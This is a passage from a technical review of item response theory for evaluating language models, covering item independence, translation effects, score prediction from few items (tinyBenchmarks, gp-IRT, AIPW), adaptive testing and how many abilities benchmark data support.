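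An item can also have low or negative discrimination because it draws on an ability that the response model leaves out. Suppose a benchmark consists mostly of law questions, and ability in law and ability in mathematics have a correlation of −0.3 across language models. A sound mathematics item with a discrimination of 2 on mathematical ability would get a discrimination of about −0.4 in a one-ability fit dominated by law. The same problem affects the item-total correlation, a simpler statistic that relates success on an item to the total score. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) warns that a low value may reflect a mixture of abilities rather than an invalid item.

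This happens in real data. When *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* fits one ability to all eight benchmarks, HarmBench items have an average loading (a standardised weight) of 0.92, and OR-Bench-Hard items average −0.64. OR-Bench-Hard items reward language models for answering harmless requests, which models that refuse readily tend not to do, so the negative loading doesn't mean the items are defective.

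Fitting several abilities can help separate the two explanations. A sound mathematics item should have a large weight on the ability that other mathematics items share, while the weights of an item with a wrong answer key should point in roughly the opposite direction to those of similar items. If the analyst allows negative weights, the fitted model can still predict answers to the miskeyed item, but a language model that matches the wrong key will receive a lower ability estimate.

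In *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested the assumption more directly. They ordered six language models by overall performance on a benchmark, ran each one 20 times on every item, and tested whether each item's success rates departed from that order by more than chance would allow. They repeated this with three sets of language models. If the order held on every item, the test should flag about 5% of items. It flagged 4–8% on MATH, 27–32% on MMLU and 48–58% on GPQA.

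The GPQA result looks very different from the six items out of 165 that Land and Bikel flagged, but the two studies tested different things. Land and Bikel tested whether success falls with ability across 114 language models. Hu and colleagues tested whether any of six models is clearly out of order on an item. A gap in one model's knowledge of chemistry could cause that, and they name specialisation as a possible cause, along with defective items and scoring errors. The multidimensional 2PL allows the order of language models to change from item to item, so these reversals are mainly evidence against a single ability.

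### Answers to different items should be independent

Items that share a reading passage, a template or an error can violate local independence, because the answer to one helps predict the answer to another even when the abilities are known. RM-Bench, one of the benchmarks in Land and Bikel's study, contains several stylistic variants of each pair of responses. Four of its items contain the same miscopied fraction, and every generative model's answers differed from the key on all four.

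If a benchmark contains ten near-copies of a question, the response model counts them as ten separate pieces of evidence. This makes ability estimates look more precise than they are. The copies also tend to get high discriminations, because success on one is correlated with success on the others.

The usual check for local independence is Yen's Q3. An analyst subtracts the predicted probability of a correct answer from each scored answer, then correlates these residuals between two items across all language models. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) reports a mean Q3 of 0.004 on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, and 0.002 on GSM8K. Adjusted Q3 exceeded 0.20 for 1.0% of item pairs on HellaSwag and 0.2% on GSM8K. The paper concludes that local independence holds reasonably well and that dependence affects only a small subset of pairs.

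A mean residual correlation near zero is weak evidence that items are independent given the abilities, because fitting the abilities makes each language model's weighted residuals sum to roughly zero. Positive correlations between some items therefore come with negative ones between others. Dependence can also affect many items even when only a small share of pairs are dependent. If a benchmark of 1,000 items consisted of 100 groups of ten near-copies, only 0.9% of its item pairs would fall within a group.

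However, some of the high Q3 values could be noise. With 100 independent language models, chance alone would put Q3 above 0.20 for about 2% of item pairs, but with 1,000 models this would almost never happen. Analysts can learn more by checking whether the pairs with high values cluster in particular passages or templates.

*AI Cartography* (2026) describes an alternative, the modification index. The response model fixes the leftover covariance between every two items at zero, and the index estimates how much the fit would improve if one of these covariances were allowed to differ from zero. A benchmark of 1,000 items has nearly 500,000 pairs, and a test at the 5% level would flag about 25,000 of them by chance, so the analyst needs a much stricter threshold. The paper also notes that differences between groups of language models can produce the same leftover correlations as related items.

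Whether items are locally independent depends on which abilities the response model includes. Adding an ability removes the dependence between items that share it. If the items share only a template, the new ability will reflect the template, and an analyst could mistake it for a capability. Keeping only one item from each group of near-copies avoids this.

### Language models as a sample from one population

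Marginal maximum likelihood and the usual standard errors for item parameters treat the language models as independent, but models fine-tuned from the same base model tend to make the same mistakes.

Suppose 114 language models belong to 19 families of six, and the residuals of family members on an item correlate at 0.3. The variance of the item's average score is then 1 + 5 × 0.3 = 2.5 times what it would be with independent models, so the 114 models provide about as much information on that average as 46 independent ones.

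Land and Bikel filtered their language models so that no two had right-or-wrong answers that correlated at 0.8 or above, which left a highest correlation of 0.78. They acknowledge that the effective number of independent models is still below 114. The filter removes near-copies but can leave whole families of related models in place. It also doesn't separate shared mistakes from shared difficulty, since the answers of two unrelated language models will correlate if the same items are easy for both. Correlating the language models' residuals after a first fit would measure relatedness better.

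*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* selected language models by leaderboard rank, size and compatibility with the testing software, criteria that don't exclude related models. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* probably counts one language model twice. The study collected a second set of answers from 16 entries in an online catalogue. Two of the entries disagreed with each other on 8.0–9.4% of items, less than the 10.0–10.2% on which each disagreed with its own earlier answers.

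Filtering out related language models also reduces the sample, and the number of models already limits the accuracy of the item parameters. An analyst could instead keep the related models and resample whole families when estimating standard errors. Leaving out one family at a time would also show whether the item parameters depend heavily on any single family.

### The same item parameters for every group

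An item shows differential item functioning (DIF) when language models of equal ability but from different groups have different chances of solving it. For example, a leaked question can show DIF because models that saw it in training would do better than equally able ones that didn't. A single discrimination vector and intercept then can't describe the item for all models.

*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* applies the idea to translations, comparing language versions of a test instead of kinds of language model. About 100 language models answered 250 MGSM problems in 11 languages and the 400 MMLU questions in seven languages. The researchers fitted separate response models to each language and, for MMLU, to each subject area as well.

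Difficulty carried over moderately well from one language to another. In the 2PL, the difficulties from two languages had an average rank correlation of 0.48 on MGSM and 0.47 on MMLU, compared with only about 0.10 on both for discriminations. Estimation error explains only part of the low correlation for discriminations. When the researchers randomly split the language models in half and fitted the 2PL to each half's results in the same MGSM language, the two sets of discriminations correlated at 0.61. Correcting for that much error would raise the 0.10 to only about 0.14, though the correction is probably too small because related language models appear in both halves.

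The researchers then tested individual items for DIF, using a response model with equal discriminations. They used the quarter of the items whose difficulty ranks varied least across languages as anchors to put the difficulties in each language on the English scale. They then tested whether each remaining item was harder or easier than in English. On average, 48% of the tested items on MGSM and 32% on MMLU had shifted significantly. On MMLU, the share ranged from 21% for Spanish to 69% for Swahili. Across both benchmarks, the average shift changed the chance of success by roughly 22 percentage points.

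Poor translation may not explain all of these shifts. The test assumed equal discriminations, so an item whose discrimination differs between languages can look as if its difficulty has shifted. Some shifts may also reflect an ability missing from the response model. For example, a long word problem in Swahili depends more on reading Swahili than a short one does. If the response model had a separate ability for Swahili, the item weights would account for much of that difference.

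Difficulty ranks were more consistent across languages for science and medicine than for other subjects, yet science, technology and mathematics questions had the highest rate of DIF, at 45%. Answers to these questions may have varied more, which would make a shift easier to detect.

The unstable discriminations matter most for the multidimensional 2PL, because the discrimination vectors define what each ability measures. An analyst who calibrates a benchmark in English shouldn't reuse those vectors for a translated version without checking them. Analysts could also use the anchor method to compare families or generations of language models evaluated on the same test, which would be a more direct check for most accuracy benchmarks.

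### One scored run and a stable ability

Most response matrices record one run of each language model on each item, so they can't distinguish between two meanings of a predicted 0.7 chance of success. The language model might succeed in 70% of its runs on the item, or 70% of language models with the same abilities might always succeed while the rest always fail.

Repeating a test provides new evidence about a model's ability when its answers vary by chance between runs, but not when it only repeats its first answer. Hu and colleagues found so many order reversals over 20 runs that run-to-run noise would rarely produce them, which suggests that answers in real data often repeat across runs. Entering 20 runs as 20 independent answers would therefore exaggerate the precision of the ability estimate.

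Results vary from run to run even at a temperature of zero, the setting that makes a language model's output as repeatable as possible. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* measured the share of items on which a catalogue entry's result differed from its own earlier result. The median share was 2.8% on Do-Not-Answer, where a trained classifier scores the replies, and 25% on TruthfulQA, where the score depends on whether a measure of similarity crosses a threshold. Much of the noise can therefore come from the scoring.

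If every TruthfulQA item were equally unstable, a disagreement rate of 25% would mean that each run had about a 15% chance of departing from the language model's usual score. Success rates would then have a floor of about 15% and a ceiling of about 85%. The 3PL and 4PL fit the TruthfulQA data no better than the 2PL, which suggests that the instability is concentrated in replies close to the threshold.

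The language model behind a name can also change. One catalogue entry's answers differed from those collected two months earlier on 33.6% of TruthfulQA items, compared with the 2.0% expected from repeated sampling. Ability estimates therefore need to be labelled with the date the answers were collected as well as the model's name.

Prompts can have a large effect too. In one experiment from the same study, a system prompt announced an evaluation and told the language model to be as cautious as possible. When the instruction applied to every item, it raised the estimated ability on HarmBench by a median of 1.69 and by as much as 3.94, on a scale where the standard deviation among language models is about 1. The instruction was deliberately strong and HarmBench tests refusal, so ordinary changes of wording should matter less on mathematics or law. But the result shows that θ describes a language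 model together with its prompt.

The same applies to reasoning effort, the amount of text a language model may generate before it answers. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* limited each reply to 1,024 tokens. On a hard mathematics benchmark, that limit could cut off long solutions and so lower the language model's estimated ability. Each combination of language model, prompt and effort could instead have its own row, as Huang and colleagues did with prompting conditions in their planning experiment. Rows for the same language model are even more closely related than rows for models from the same family, so they shouldn't count as independent test-takers during calibration.

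### Checking for unusual answer patterns

Person-fit statistics identify rows of the response matrix that are improbable under the fitted model. Suppose a language model has probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 of solving three equally discriminating items. The probability that it solves only the two easiest is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.405, and the probability that it solves only the two hardest is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.005. Both rows have two correct answers and give the same ability estimate, but the second is 81 times less probable.

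The common statistic l_z takes the log-likelihood of a model's whole row of answers, subtracts its expected value at the estimated ability, and divides by its standard deviation. A strongly negative value indicates an unusual pattern. In theory, a tenth of ordinary test-takers fall below about −1.28. On HarmBench, the lowest tenth of 171 language models fell below −0.87. This may be partly because ability is estimated from the same answers, which makes each row look more ordinary. A cut-off based on real language models is therefore safer than the theoretical one.

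Person-fit statistics such as l_z can detect a change in behaviour on some items but often miss one that affects all of them. When the instruction to be cautious applied to only part of HarmBench, l_z flagged at least 80% of the runs under each of the three wordings tested. When it applied to every item, l_z flagged only 18–20% under two of the wordings, because a uniform change looks much like a different level of ability.

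An unusual pattern can have several possible causes. Land and Bikel found that one reward model, a language model trained to score responses, agreed with 78% of the answer keys they had flagged as wrong, compared with 38% for similar models. The benchmark's labels may have been in its training data, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to that kind of test. A specialised language model can also look abnormal in a one-ability fit if it fails easy mathematics questions and solves hard legal ones. Computing the expected answers from its full ability vector removes that kind of false alarm.

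## Experiments that predict unseen answers and scores

A response model can predict well even when the data violate its assumptions. An evaluator who only wants to estimate a benchmark score without running the full benchmark mainly needs to know how far off the predictions are.

### The design and the error to beat

Most of these experiments calibrate the response model on one group of language models and test it on another. The researchers estimate a test model's ability vector from its answers to a few items, predict its other answers, and compare the resulting score with its actual score, which has already been recorded.

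The usual measure of success is the mean absolute error, the average distance between predicted and actual scores in percentage points.

A plain average over a few random items already estimates a language model's accuracy with a small error. For a model with a true accuracy of 70%, accuracy on 100 random items has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3/100), or 4.6 points. If the errors are roughly normal, the mean absolute error is about 0.8 times that, or 3.7 points, and with 400 items it falls to 1.8 points. This baseline needs no response model and no calibration group, so a more elaborate method is worth using only if its error is smaller with the same number of items.

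The difficulty of prediction also depends on how the researchers split the language models. A random split usually leaves models closely related to the test models in the calibration group. Splitting by date, developer or ability makes prediction harder and is closer to real use, since evaluators mostly want scores for new models.

The design also assumes that every calibration model has answered every item, but real archives have gaps. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) calls data sparse when few language models have answered any items from a given task, and unpaired when language models have few items in common. Missing cells can be left out of the likelihood, but the likelihood provides no way to compare two groups of language models with no shared items. A standard-normal prior would then give both groups about the same average ability, even if one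 were much stronger.

### How tinyBenchmarks chooses items

Maia Polo and colleagues ran the first experiments with the multidimensional 2PL. Their largest dataset contained 395 language models' answers to about 29,000 items from the six components of the Open LLM Leaderboard. They also analysed one component, MMLU, separately. They repeated the experiments on 30 language models from HELM and 100 from AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 prompts on which GPT-4 compares each reply with a reference reply. For the leaderboard, they put three quarters of the language models in the calibration group and left out either a random quarter or the most recent quarter.

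They compared three ways to choose the items that a new language model has to answer. Stratified random sampling draws equally from each subject. Correctness clustering groups items with similar patterns of right and wrong answers across the calibration group, then picks the item nearest the centre of each cluster as an anchor point. Each anchor point is weighted by its cluster's share of the benchmark, so one whose cluster contains 300 of MMLU's 14,000 items would count for 2.1% of the estimated score.

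The third way clusters the items by their estimated parameters (α, β), which describe each item with at most 16 numbers rather than about 300 right or wrong answers. If two items have the same α and β, every language model has the same chance of success on both, so one can represent the other. The clusters depend on the units of the abilities but not on the arbitrary orientation of the ability axes, because rotating the axes doesn't change the distances between items.

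### From a few answers to a full score

Suppose that a language model has answered n of a benchmark's N items. Its full score is the average of N answers, of which N − n are unknown. If the response model is correct, the expected value of each unknown answer is its predicted probability, and no other guess has a lower expected squared error. Filling in the gaps this way gives the performance-IRT estimator:

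p-IRT = (n/N) × (accuracy on the answered items) + (1 − n/N) × (average predicted probability on the rest)

For example, if a language model answers 100 of 1,000 items and gets 66 right, and its average predicted probability of a correct answer on the other 900 is 0.71, its estimated score is 0.1 × 0.66 + 0.9 × 0.71 = 0.705. If it answers 100 of MMLU's 14,000 items, the observed accuracy has a direct weight of 0.7%, but those answers also determine the ability vector used to predict the rest. This vector can be estimated from several components at once, so 100 answers on each of the leaderboard's six components provide 600 answers for predicting the score on each one.

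Maia Polo and colleagues prove that p-IRT approaches the best possible prediction as the number of answers grows, provided that the true item parameters are known. If the equation is wrong, though, more answers don't remove the error until they cover much of the benchmark. The generalised estimator, gp-IRT, therefore mixes p-IRT with the weighted accuracy on the answered items:

gp-IRT = λ × (weighted accuracy) + (1 − λ) × p-IRT

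To choose λ, they treat the weighted accuracy as unbiased with variance v, and p-IRT as having a bias b but no variance. The expected squared error of the mixture is then

λ²v + (1 − λ)²b²

Setting its derivative to zero gives λ = b²/(v + b²). For random items, v is σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of a language model's answers across items, so

λ = b²/(σ²/n + b²)

With b = 0.03, σ² = 0.2 and n = 100, λ is 0.0009/(0.002 + 0.0009) = 0.31. Under these assumptions, the root mean squared error is 2.5 points, compared with 3 points for p-IRT and 4.5 for the observed accuracy alone. With 1,000 answers, λ rises to 0.82 because the observed accuracy is more reliable. Maia Polo and colleagues assume that anchor points halve the standard error of a random sample, so by default they divide σ² by 4. With 100 answers, that raises λ from 0.31 to 0.64.

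To estimate b, they fit the response model to some of the language models in the calibration group. They then estimate the abilities of the others from half the items, predict their scores on the other half, and average the absolute errors. So b indicates the likely error for language models similar to those in the calibration group. If the bias on an unusual new model were 10 points instead of 3, λ would still be 0.31, and the estimate would be biased by 0.69 × 10 = 6.9 points.

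### What tinyBenchmarks found

With 100 items per component, the best methods had an average error of about 2 points on all four benchmarks. On MMLU, the error was at most 4 points for all but one of 99 randomly chosen test models, and the exception had an extremely low score. For language models released in the three weeks after 30 December 2023, the average error on MMLU was 1.9 points. gp-IRT, which combines the weighted accuracy with the response model's predictions, always did at least as well as the weighted accuracy alone.

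To match gp-IRT with 100 items, random sampling needed more than 400 items on MMLU, 400 per component on the leaderboard, and 200 on AlpacaEval. The method itself therefore reduces the number of items needed roughly fourfold on MMLU and the leaderboard, and twofold on AlpacaEval. Random sampling alone would achieve the rest of the 140-fold reduction on MMLU, from 14,000 items to 100. These comparisons used random splits, which are the easier condition.

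The split by date gave similar errors. Its test group covered only about three weeks of leaderboard entries, so Maia Polo and colleagues also tried putting the most recent 75% of the language models in the test group. This extended the period to three months and changed the errors little. However, Krumdick and colleagues note that most models on the Open LLM Leaderboard are adapted from a small set of base models. A later entry may be a new variant of a familiar model, so these results are weak evidence about errors on a new generation of models.

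A separate test used 40 language models specialised in fields such as code, biology or finance. On MMLU, correctness clustering became clearly less accurate for these models, while clustering by (α, β) lost only a little accuracy. This is probably because some columns of right and wrong answers match by coincidence. A history question and a programming question might have nearly the same column among general-purpose language models, but a model specialised in code would break the match. The fitted parameters smooth out some of these coincidences. They also spread the weights more evenly over the anchor points, so the estimate depends less on a few items.

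This is good evidence for describing items by their fitted parameters, but it doesn't show that the items needed several abilities, because Maia Polo and colleagues never tried fewer than two dimensions.

### Choosing items by Fisher information

Anchor points are the same for every language model. An adaptive test instead chooses each item in light of the answers so far, usually by Fisher information, which measures how precisely an answer pins down the ability. In the one-ability 2PL, an item's information is

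I = a²p(1 − p)

An item's information about ability is largest where the chance of success p is 0.5, and it grows with the square of the discrimination a. Information from independent answers adds up, and the variance of any unbiased estimate of ability is at least one divided by the total. The test selects the most informative item at the current ability estimate, updates the estimate and repeats.

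With several abilities, the information is a matrix:

I = p(1 − p)ααᵀ

The diagonal entries of the information matrix give the information about each ability on its own, and the off-diagonal entries show how the errors in different abilities are linked. A single item provides information only along its own direction α, so an answer reduces uncertainty about one mixture of abilities but not about mixtures at right angles to it.

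In an invented example, item A has α = (1.5, 0.2) and β = 0.5, item B has α = (0.3, 1.2) and β = 1.0, and a language model's two abilities have a standard-normal prior. At abilities (0, 0), the diagonal entries of the Fisher information matrix add up to 0.54 for A and 0.30 for B. An answer to A would lower the variance of the first ability from 1 to about 0.66, and an answer to B would lower the variance of the second from 1 to about 0.78. Each answer would barely affect the variance of the other ability.

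Which item is better depends on what the evaluator wants to predict. Krumdick and colleagues use V-optimality, a criterion from the statistical theory of experimental design. Let C be the covariance matrix of the current uncertainty about θ. The variance of the logit for a target item with discrimination vector αₜ is αₜᵀCαₜ. V-optimality picks the question that most reduces the sum of these variances over all the target items. For a candidate with discrimination vector α, the reduction is

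p(1 − p)cᵀMc / (1 + p(1 − p)α·c)

where c = Cα and M is the sum of αₜαₜᵀ over the target items. If the target benchmark consists of items like B, the variance of each target logit starts at 1.53. An answer to A would lower it to 1.46, and an answer to an item like B would lower it to 1.18. V-optimality picks B, although A has more information in total.

V-optimality counts errors in logits in full, even when they have little effect on the predicted score, which depends on probabilities. For example, if a language model is almost certain to solve an item, a large error in its logit hardly changes the predicted score. The criterion is a convenient approximation to the evaluator's goal, and Krumdick and colleagues chose it because it worked best in their preliminary experiments.

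### Predicting scores on other tasks

Krumdick and colleagues collected the answers of 65 language models to 109,564 items from 163 tasks. They drew 20 random splits, each with 55 language models for calibration and 10 for testing. In their main experiment, a test model answered items from 16 tasks, and the response model predicted its scores on 112 other tasks. The response model had three abilities, including the general one described earlier.

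The 112 tasks were new to the test models, but the calibration group had already answered them, so the tasks' item parameters were available. The experiment therefore shows how well a few answers predict results on other established benchmarks. It does not test whether they would predict results on a benchmark that no language model had yet taken.

The mean absolute error on the 112 tasks was under 7 points after 16 adaptively chosen items and under 6 after 128. Part of this error is noise in the scores being predicted, since each came from 128 withheld items. If a language model's true success rate on a task were 70%, a prediction of exactly 70% would still miss such a score by 3.2 points on average. If the errors are roughly normal, removing that much noise would lower a 7-point error only to about 6.2, so most of the error comes from the predictions.

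At 16 items, a one-ability 2PL with Fisher selection did about as well as the three-ability version. It was better on SQuAD but worse on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. By 128 items, the three-ability version had lower error on every task and for almost every language model. Even at 16 items, it had much lower error for Qwen2-Math-7B-Instruct, a model specialised for mathematics and the hardest one to predict.

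The extra abilities made almost no difference within a single task. The table shows each method's mean absolute error, in points, when it used the test model's answers to some items in a task to predict the model's score on other items in that task. Each method used its best way of choosing items.

| Method | 2 items | 8 items | 16 items | 32 items | 128 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task average, adjusted towards other models | 15.17 | 10.55 | 8.52 | 6.35 | 4.11 |
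| Linear regression | 10.20 | 7.90 | 6.33 | 5.29 | 3.74 |
| Rasch model | 11.76 | 8.65 | 6.91 | 5.33 | 3.52 |
| One-ability 2PL | 8.93 | 6.48 | 5.39 | 4.67 | 3.41 |
| Three abilities | 8.53 | 6.42 | 5.46 | 4.58 | 3.38 |

With eight or more items, the models with one and three abilities differ by less than 0.1 point. Both beat the simple task average by about 3 points at 16 items, but by only 0.7 at 128. A response model therefore helps most when answers are scarce, and including several abilities helps mainly when the evaluator predicts from one kind of task to another.

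The regression baseline has an advantage on the 112 other tasks because it fits a separate equation for each task and each set of answered items. When the evaluator chose all the items in advance, the baseline still did worse than the three-ability version until about 1,024 items, where it began to do better. With that many answers, a flexible regression has less need for the response model's structure.

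Items also differ in cost. For GPT-4o, an average question about faulty tables from BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, costs 60 times as much as an MMLU question about world religions. Krumdick and colleagues divided each item's selection score by the average number of tokens, or pieces of text, it required. This reduced the tokens needed to reach a 7-point error from 141,000 to 22,000. Choosing the cheapest items regardless of how informative they were worked much worse.

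These results come from random splits of 65 language models, 17 of which belong to the Qwen series, so most test groups had related models in the calibration group. The dataset also leaves out models built for extended reasoning. A check on one such model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, found no clear loss of accuracy across eight withheld tasks, but one model is too few to establish whether this holds for reasoning models generally, which are now common.

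### Language models stronger than the calibration group

*How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) reports much less favourable results. It compares 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, each with results from at least 84 models. In one condition, the calibration and test groups were random, while in the other, the calibration group was the weaker half of the models and the test group was the strongest 30%. The table gives the mean absolute error in points for five of the methods.

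| Method | Similar models, 50 items | Similar models, 100 items | Stronger models, 50 items | Stronger models, 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over random items | 4.8 | 3.3 | 4.6 | 3.1 |
| Regression on random items | 2.9 | 2.1 | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| p-IRT | 3.5 | 2.1 | 5.1 | 3.7 |
| gp-IRT | 3.3 | 2.1 | 4.7 | 3.4 |
| AIPW | 3.3 | 2.3 | 4.0 | 2.8 |

On similar models, p-IRT and gp-IRT clearly beat the random average. At 50 items, a ridge regression (a linear regression that keeps its weights small) that predicted the full score from the answers on random items beat it by a larger margin, so good predictions don't require careful item selection. On stronger models, gp-IRT did slightly worse than the random average. The regression failed badly, probably because it had learned total scores typical of weaker models.

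Zhang and colleagues also conclude that random sampling with twice as many items beats every method, even on similar models, but their averages support this only for stronger models. On similar models, averaging 100 random items gave an error of 3.3 points. With 50 items, gp-IRT matched that error and the regression had a lower one. On stronger models, 100 random items gave an error of 3.1 points, compared with 4.0 for the best method with 50 items.

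The best method on stronger models was augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW), which uses predictions only to correct a random sample:

AIPW = (accuracy on the answered items) + (1 − n/N) × (average prediction on the rest − average prediction on the answered items)

In the earlier example, 66 of 100 answers were correct and the average prediction on the other 900 items was 0.71. If the average prediction on the 100 answered items is 0.69, the sample was slightly harder than the rest of the benchmark. The correction is then 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018, which raises the estimate from 0.66 to 0.678. If every prediction were too high by the same amount, the excess would cancel out, whereas p-IRT would include nearly all of it in the score.

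Zhang and colleagues made the predictions with ridge regression, but the formula would also work with probabilities from a multidimensional 2PL. It requires randomly chosen items. An evaluator who picks the most informative items loses this protection, because the errors on those items may differ from the errors on the rest. AIPW's advantage is modest. On stronger models, it reduced the average error by about 13% with 50 items and by only 2% with 200.

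Response models predict the results of stronger language models poorly, partly because the calibration data contain little information about the hardest items. Krumdick and colleagues drop any item that every calibration model fails and predict that all other language models will fail it too. If such items make up a tenth of a benchmark and a new language model solves half of them, its predicted score is 5 points too low. The problem is milder for items that nearly all the calibration models fail.

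An item's discrimination can also differ between weaker and stronger models. Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, compared item-total correlations in the 14 best of 70 language models with those in the rest. Items that separated the weaker models well often didn't separate the stronger ones. Some items that did separate the stronger models were ones that all the weaker models failed. The correlations agreed better when the researchers split the models at random, so the difference in ability is the likely cause.

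The split in Zhang and colleagues' experiment makes prediction harder than in ordinary use, where an evaluator can calibrate on the best language models available instead of leaving out the top half. Maia Polo and colleagues recommend regularly updating the items and their parameters with results from newer models. The tinyBenchmarks split by date is milder, so the error for a typical new release probably lies between the errors in the two experiments. Zhang and colleagues also found that errors tended to rise as a test model's pattern of answers differed more from those of the calibration group. An evaluator can estimate this similarity from the first few answers and switch to a larger random sample when it is low.

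### Close comparisons and longer tests

An average error of 2 points may be acceptable for predicting one language model's score but too large for comparing two models. If the errors are normal and independent, the predictions would rank two models whose true scores differ by 2 points in the wrong order about 29% of the time.

Madaan and colleagues tested tinyBenchmarks on such comparisons. They trained ten language models that differed only in their random starting values and scored them on the full benchmarks and on the 100 chosen items. The table shows the mean score and, in brackets, the standard deviation across the ten training runs, averaged over training.

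| Benchmark | Full benchmark | 100 anchor items | With gp-IRT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-C | 39.7 (0.80) | 46.2 (1.80) | 42.3 (1.86) |
| GSM8K | 4.1 (0.41) | 3.2 (1.16) | 4.6 (1.49) |
| HellaSwag | 70.1 (0.21) | 71.8 (2.06) | 68.8 (2.42) |

The gp-IRT means were within 3 points of the full scores, in line with the original results. But the spread between nearly identical language models was two to twelve times as large on the short tests as on the full ones, and gp-IRT increased it slightly. A developer testing a small change in training could easily mistake this noise for an improvement. Across 70 varied language models, the short tests reversed up to 12% of pairwise comparisons, with more reversals among the better models.

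These comparisons are with the full benchmark, and any test of 100 items would be noisier than one of 10,000. They show that 100 items are too few to distinguish models with similar scores, but not that anchor items are worse than random ones.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* makes that second comparison on eight safety benchmarks. It fits a 2PL model with one ability to each benchmark and uses 20 random splits of the language models, with three quarters of the models in each split used for calibration. The same regression predicts full scores from short-test results for both the adaptive and the random tests, so the differences between them come from the choice of items.

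With about ten items, adaptive selection's error was 18–34% lower than random selection's on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard. With 25 items the advantage shrank to 4–21%, and by 50 items random selection matched or beat adaptive selection on five of the eight benchmarks. One likely reason is that a benchmark score counts every item equally, while adaptive selection favours items with high discriminations. Once a test has measured the ability well, the remaining error comes from items that the ability predicts poorly, and a random sample represents those items better. The split-half checks also showed that some of the chosen items have overestimated discriminations.

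On a composite of all eight benchmarks, adaptive selection kept its advantage over random selection up to a larger number of items. With 25 items, its error was 22% lower than that of random selection, which needed about 55 items to reach the same error. The two converged beyond 100 items. The study also built fixed 25-item tests for three broader abilities found across the benchmarks. For refusal strictness, the root mean squared error on new language models was 0.047, compared with 0.062 for random items. For contextual harm, the two were almost equal, at 0.065 and 0.067. An evaluator who can use only ten items has a good reason to choose them by information, but with 50 or 100, random items and a good correction may do as well.

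### What successful predictions show about the abilities

Accurate predictions show that benchmark answers are highly redundant, so a few carry information about many others. The multidimensional 2PL is one way to use that redundancy. The ridge regression in Zhang and colleagues' study has no ability parameters, yet on similar models it predicted scores at least as well as gp-IRT. Accurate predictions alone are therefore weak evidence that language models have the particular abilities in a fitted response model.

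They also can't identify the right axes, since every rotation of a fit gives the same predictions.

Comparing response models with different numbers of abilities is more informative. Krumdick and colleagues found that three abilities predicted scores on other tasks better than one once 128 answers were available. This suggests that language models differ in more than one way, and the large improvement for a mathematics model fits that explanation. Within single tasks, three abilities and one predicted about equally well, which suggests that one ability is nearly enough to account for a score on a narrow benchmark.

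An extra ability that improves predictions may still reflect a habit, such as a bias towards particular option letters, rather than a skill. Researchers could test for this by predicting results on one task from results on another that shares its subject but not its format, such as multiple-choice and free-response mathematics. If the extra ability improves predictions only when the formats match, it probably reflects the format.

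*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* points out that even if a short test reproduces a safety benchmark's score, the benchmark may not predict safe behaviour in deployment. Likewise, an ability estimate that predicts MMLU accuracy is only as relevant to legal or medical work as MMLU itself. Testing that relevance requires results from that work, such as expert ratings of a language model's legal advice.

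## How many abilities the data show, and what they are

An evaluator who only wants predictions can try several values for the number of abilities, d, and keep the one that best predicts withheld answers. Some researchers also treat d as a finding about language models. How well the data support that finding depends on the criterion for choosing d and on which benchmarks and language models were included in the fit.

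### Why the criteria disagree

Held-out likelihood is the probability that the fitted response model gives to answers not used in fitting it. An extra ability raises it only if the pattern it describes recurs in new data. AIC and BIC instead use the fit to all the answers and add a penalty for each parameter. Parallel analysis needs no response model. It computes the eigenvalues of the table of correlations between items, each of which measures how much of the variation among language models lies along one direction. It then counts the eigenvalues that are larger than nearly all of those from random data of the same size.

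*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* applies all four criteria to the same answers, which come from the 134 language models with a valid score on each of 5,055 items. The researchers fitted the multidimensional 2PL with one to four abilities and let every item depend on every ability. For the held-out likelihood, they calibrated the items on four fifths of the models and computed the probability of each remaining model's full set of answers.

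The table shows how each added ability changed the four measures. Gains in log L are in nats, the unit of a natural logarithm. A negative change in AIC or BIC is an improvement.

| Ability added | Gain in held-out log L | Gain in log L on all data | Change in AIC | Change in BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 14,718 | 17,995 | −25,881 | −11,235 |
| Third | 6,794 | 11,297 | −12,487 | +2,156 |
| Fourth | 2,286 | 7,396 | −4,688 | +9,951 |

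The held-out loss, averaged over all 677,370 answers, was 0.416 with one ability, 0.394 with two, 0.384 with three and 0.380 with four. The improvement shrank quickly with each added ability, but the loss was still falling at four, the most the researchers tried.

AIC and the held-out criterion nearly agree here, although the paper uses the steady fall in AIC to argue for the held-out one. Half the fall in AIC estimates the gain on new data, and it is 12,941, 6,244 and 2,344 for the first, second and third added abilities. BIC differs from both, with its minimum at two abilities.

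AIC and BIC give different results because they penalise added weights differently. Each added ability brings about 5,050 new weights, one per item, so it must raise the log-likelihood on all the data by about 5,050 to lower AIC and, with n = 134, by about 12,400 to lower BIC. The second, third and fourth abilities raised it by 17,995, 11,297 and 7,396 respectively, so all three lower AIC but only the second lowers BIC.

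BIC also depends on what counts as an observation. The paper sets n to the number of language models, the usual convention when the abilities have been averaged out. If n were the number of answers, each new ability would need a gain of about 33,900, and BIC would select a single ability. Counting answers instead of models raises log n from 4.9 to 13.4, whereas counting answers instead of people in a test of 5,000 people on 30 items would raise it only from 8.5 to 11.9. The claim that BIC favours two abilities therefore means little here unless the analyst states n.

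Parallel analysis of the items gave the highest count, 22, which the paper treats as an upper bound. With 134 language models, the correlation table for 5,055 items has at most 133 non-zero eigenvalues, which add up to 5,055. In random data they would average 38, and the largest would be about 51. The method therefore counts any direction that explains slightly more than 1% of the total variation. Because the random data contain no families of language models, a habit shared by one family could be enough to pass this threshold.

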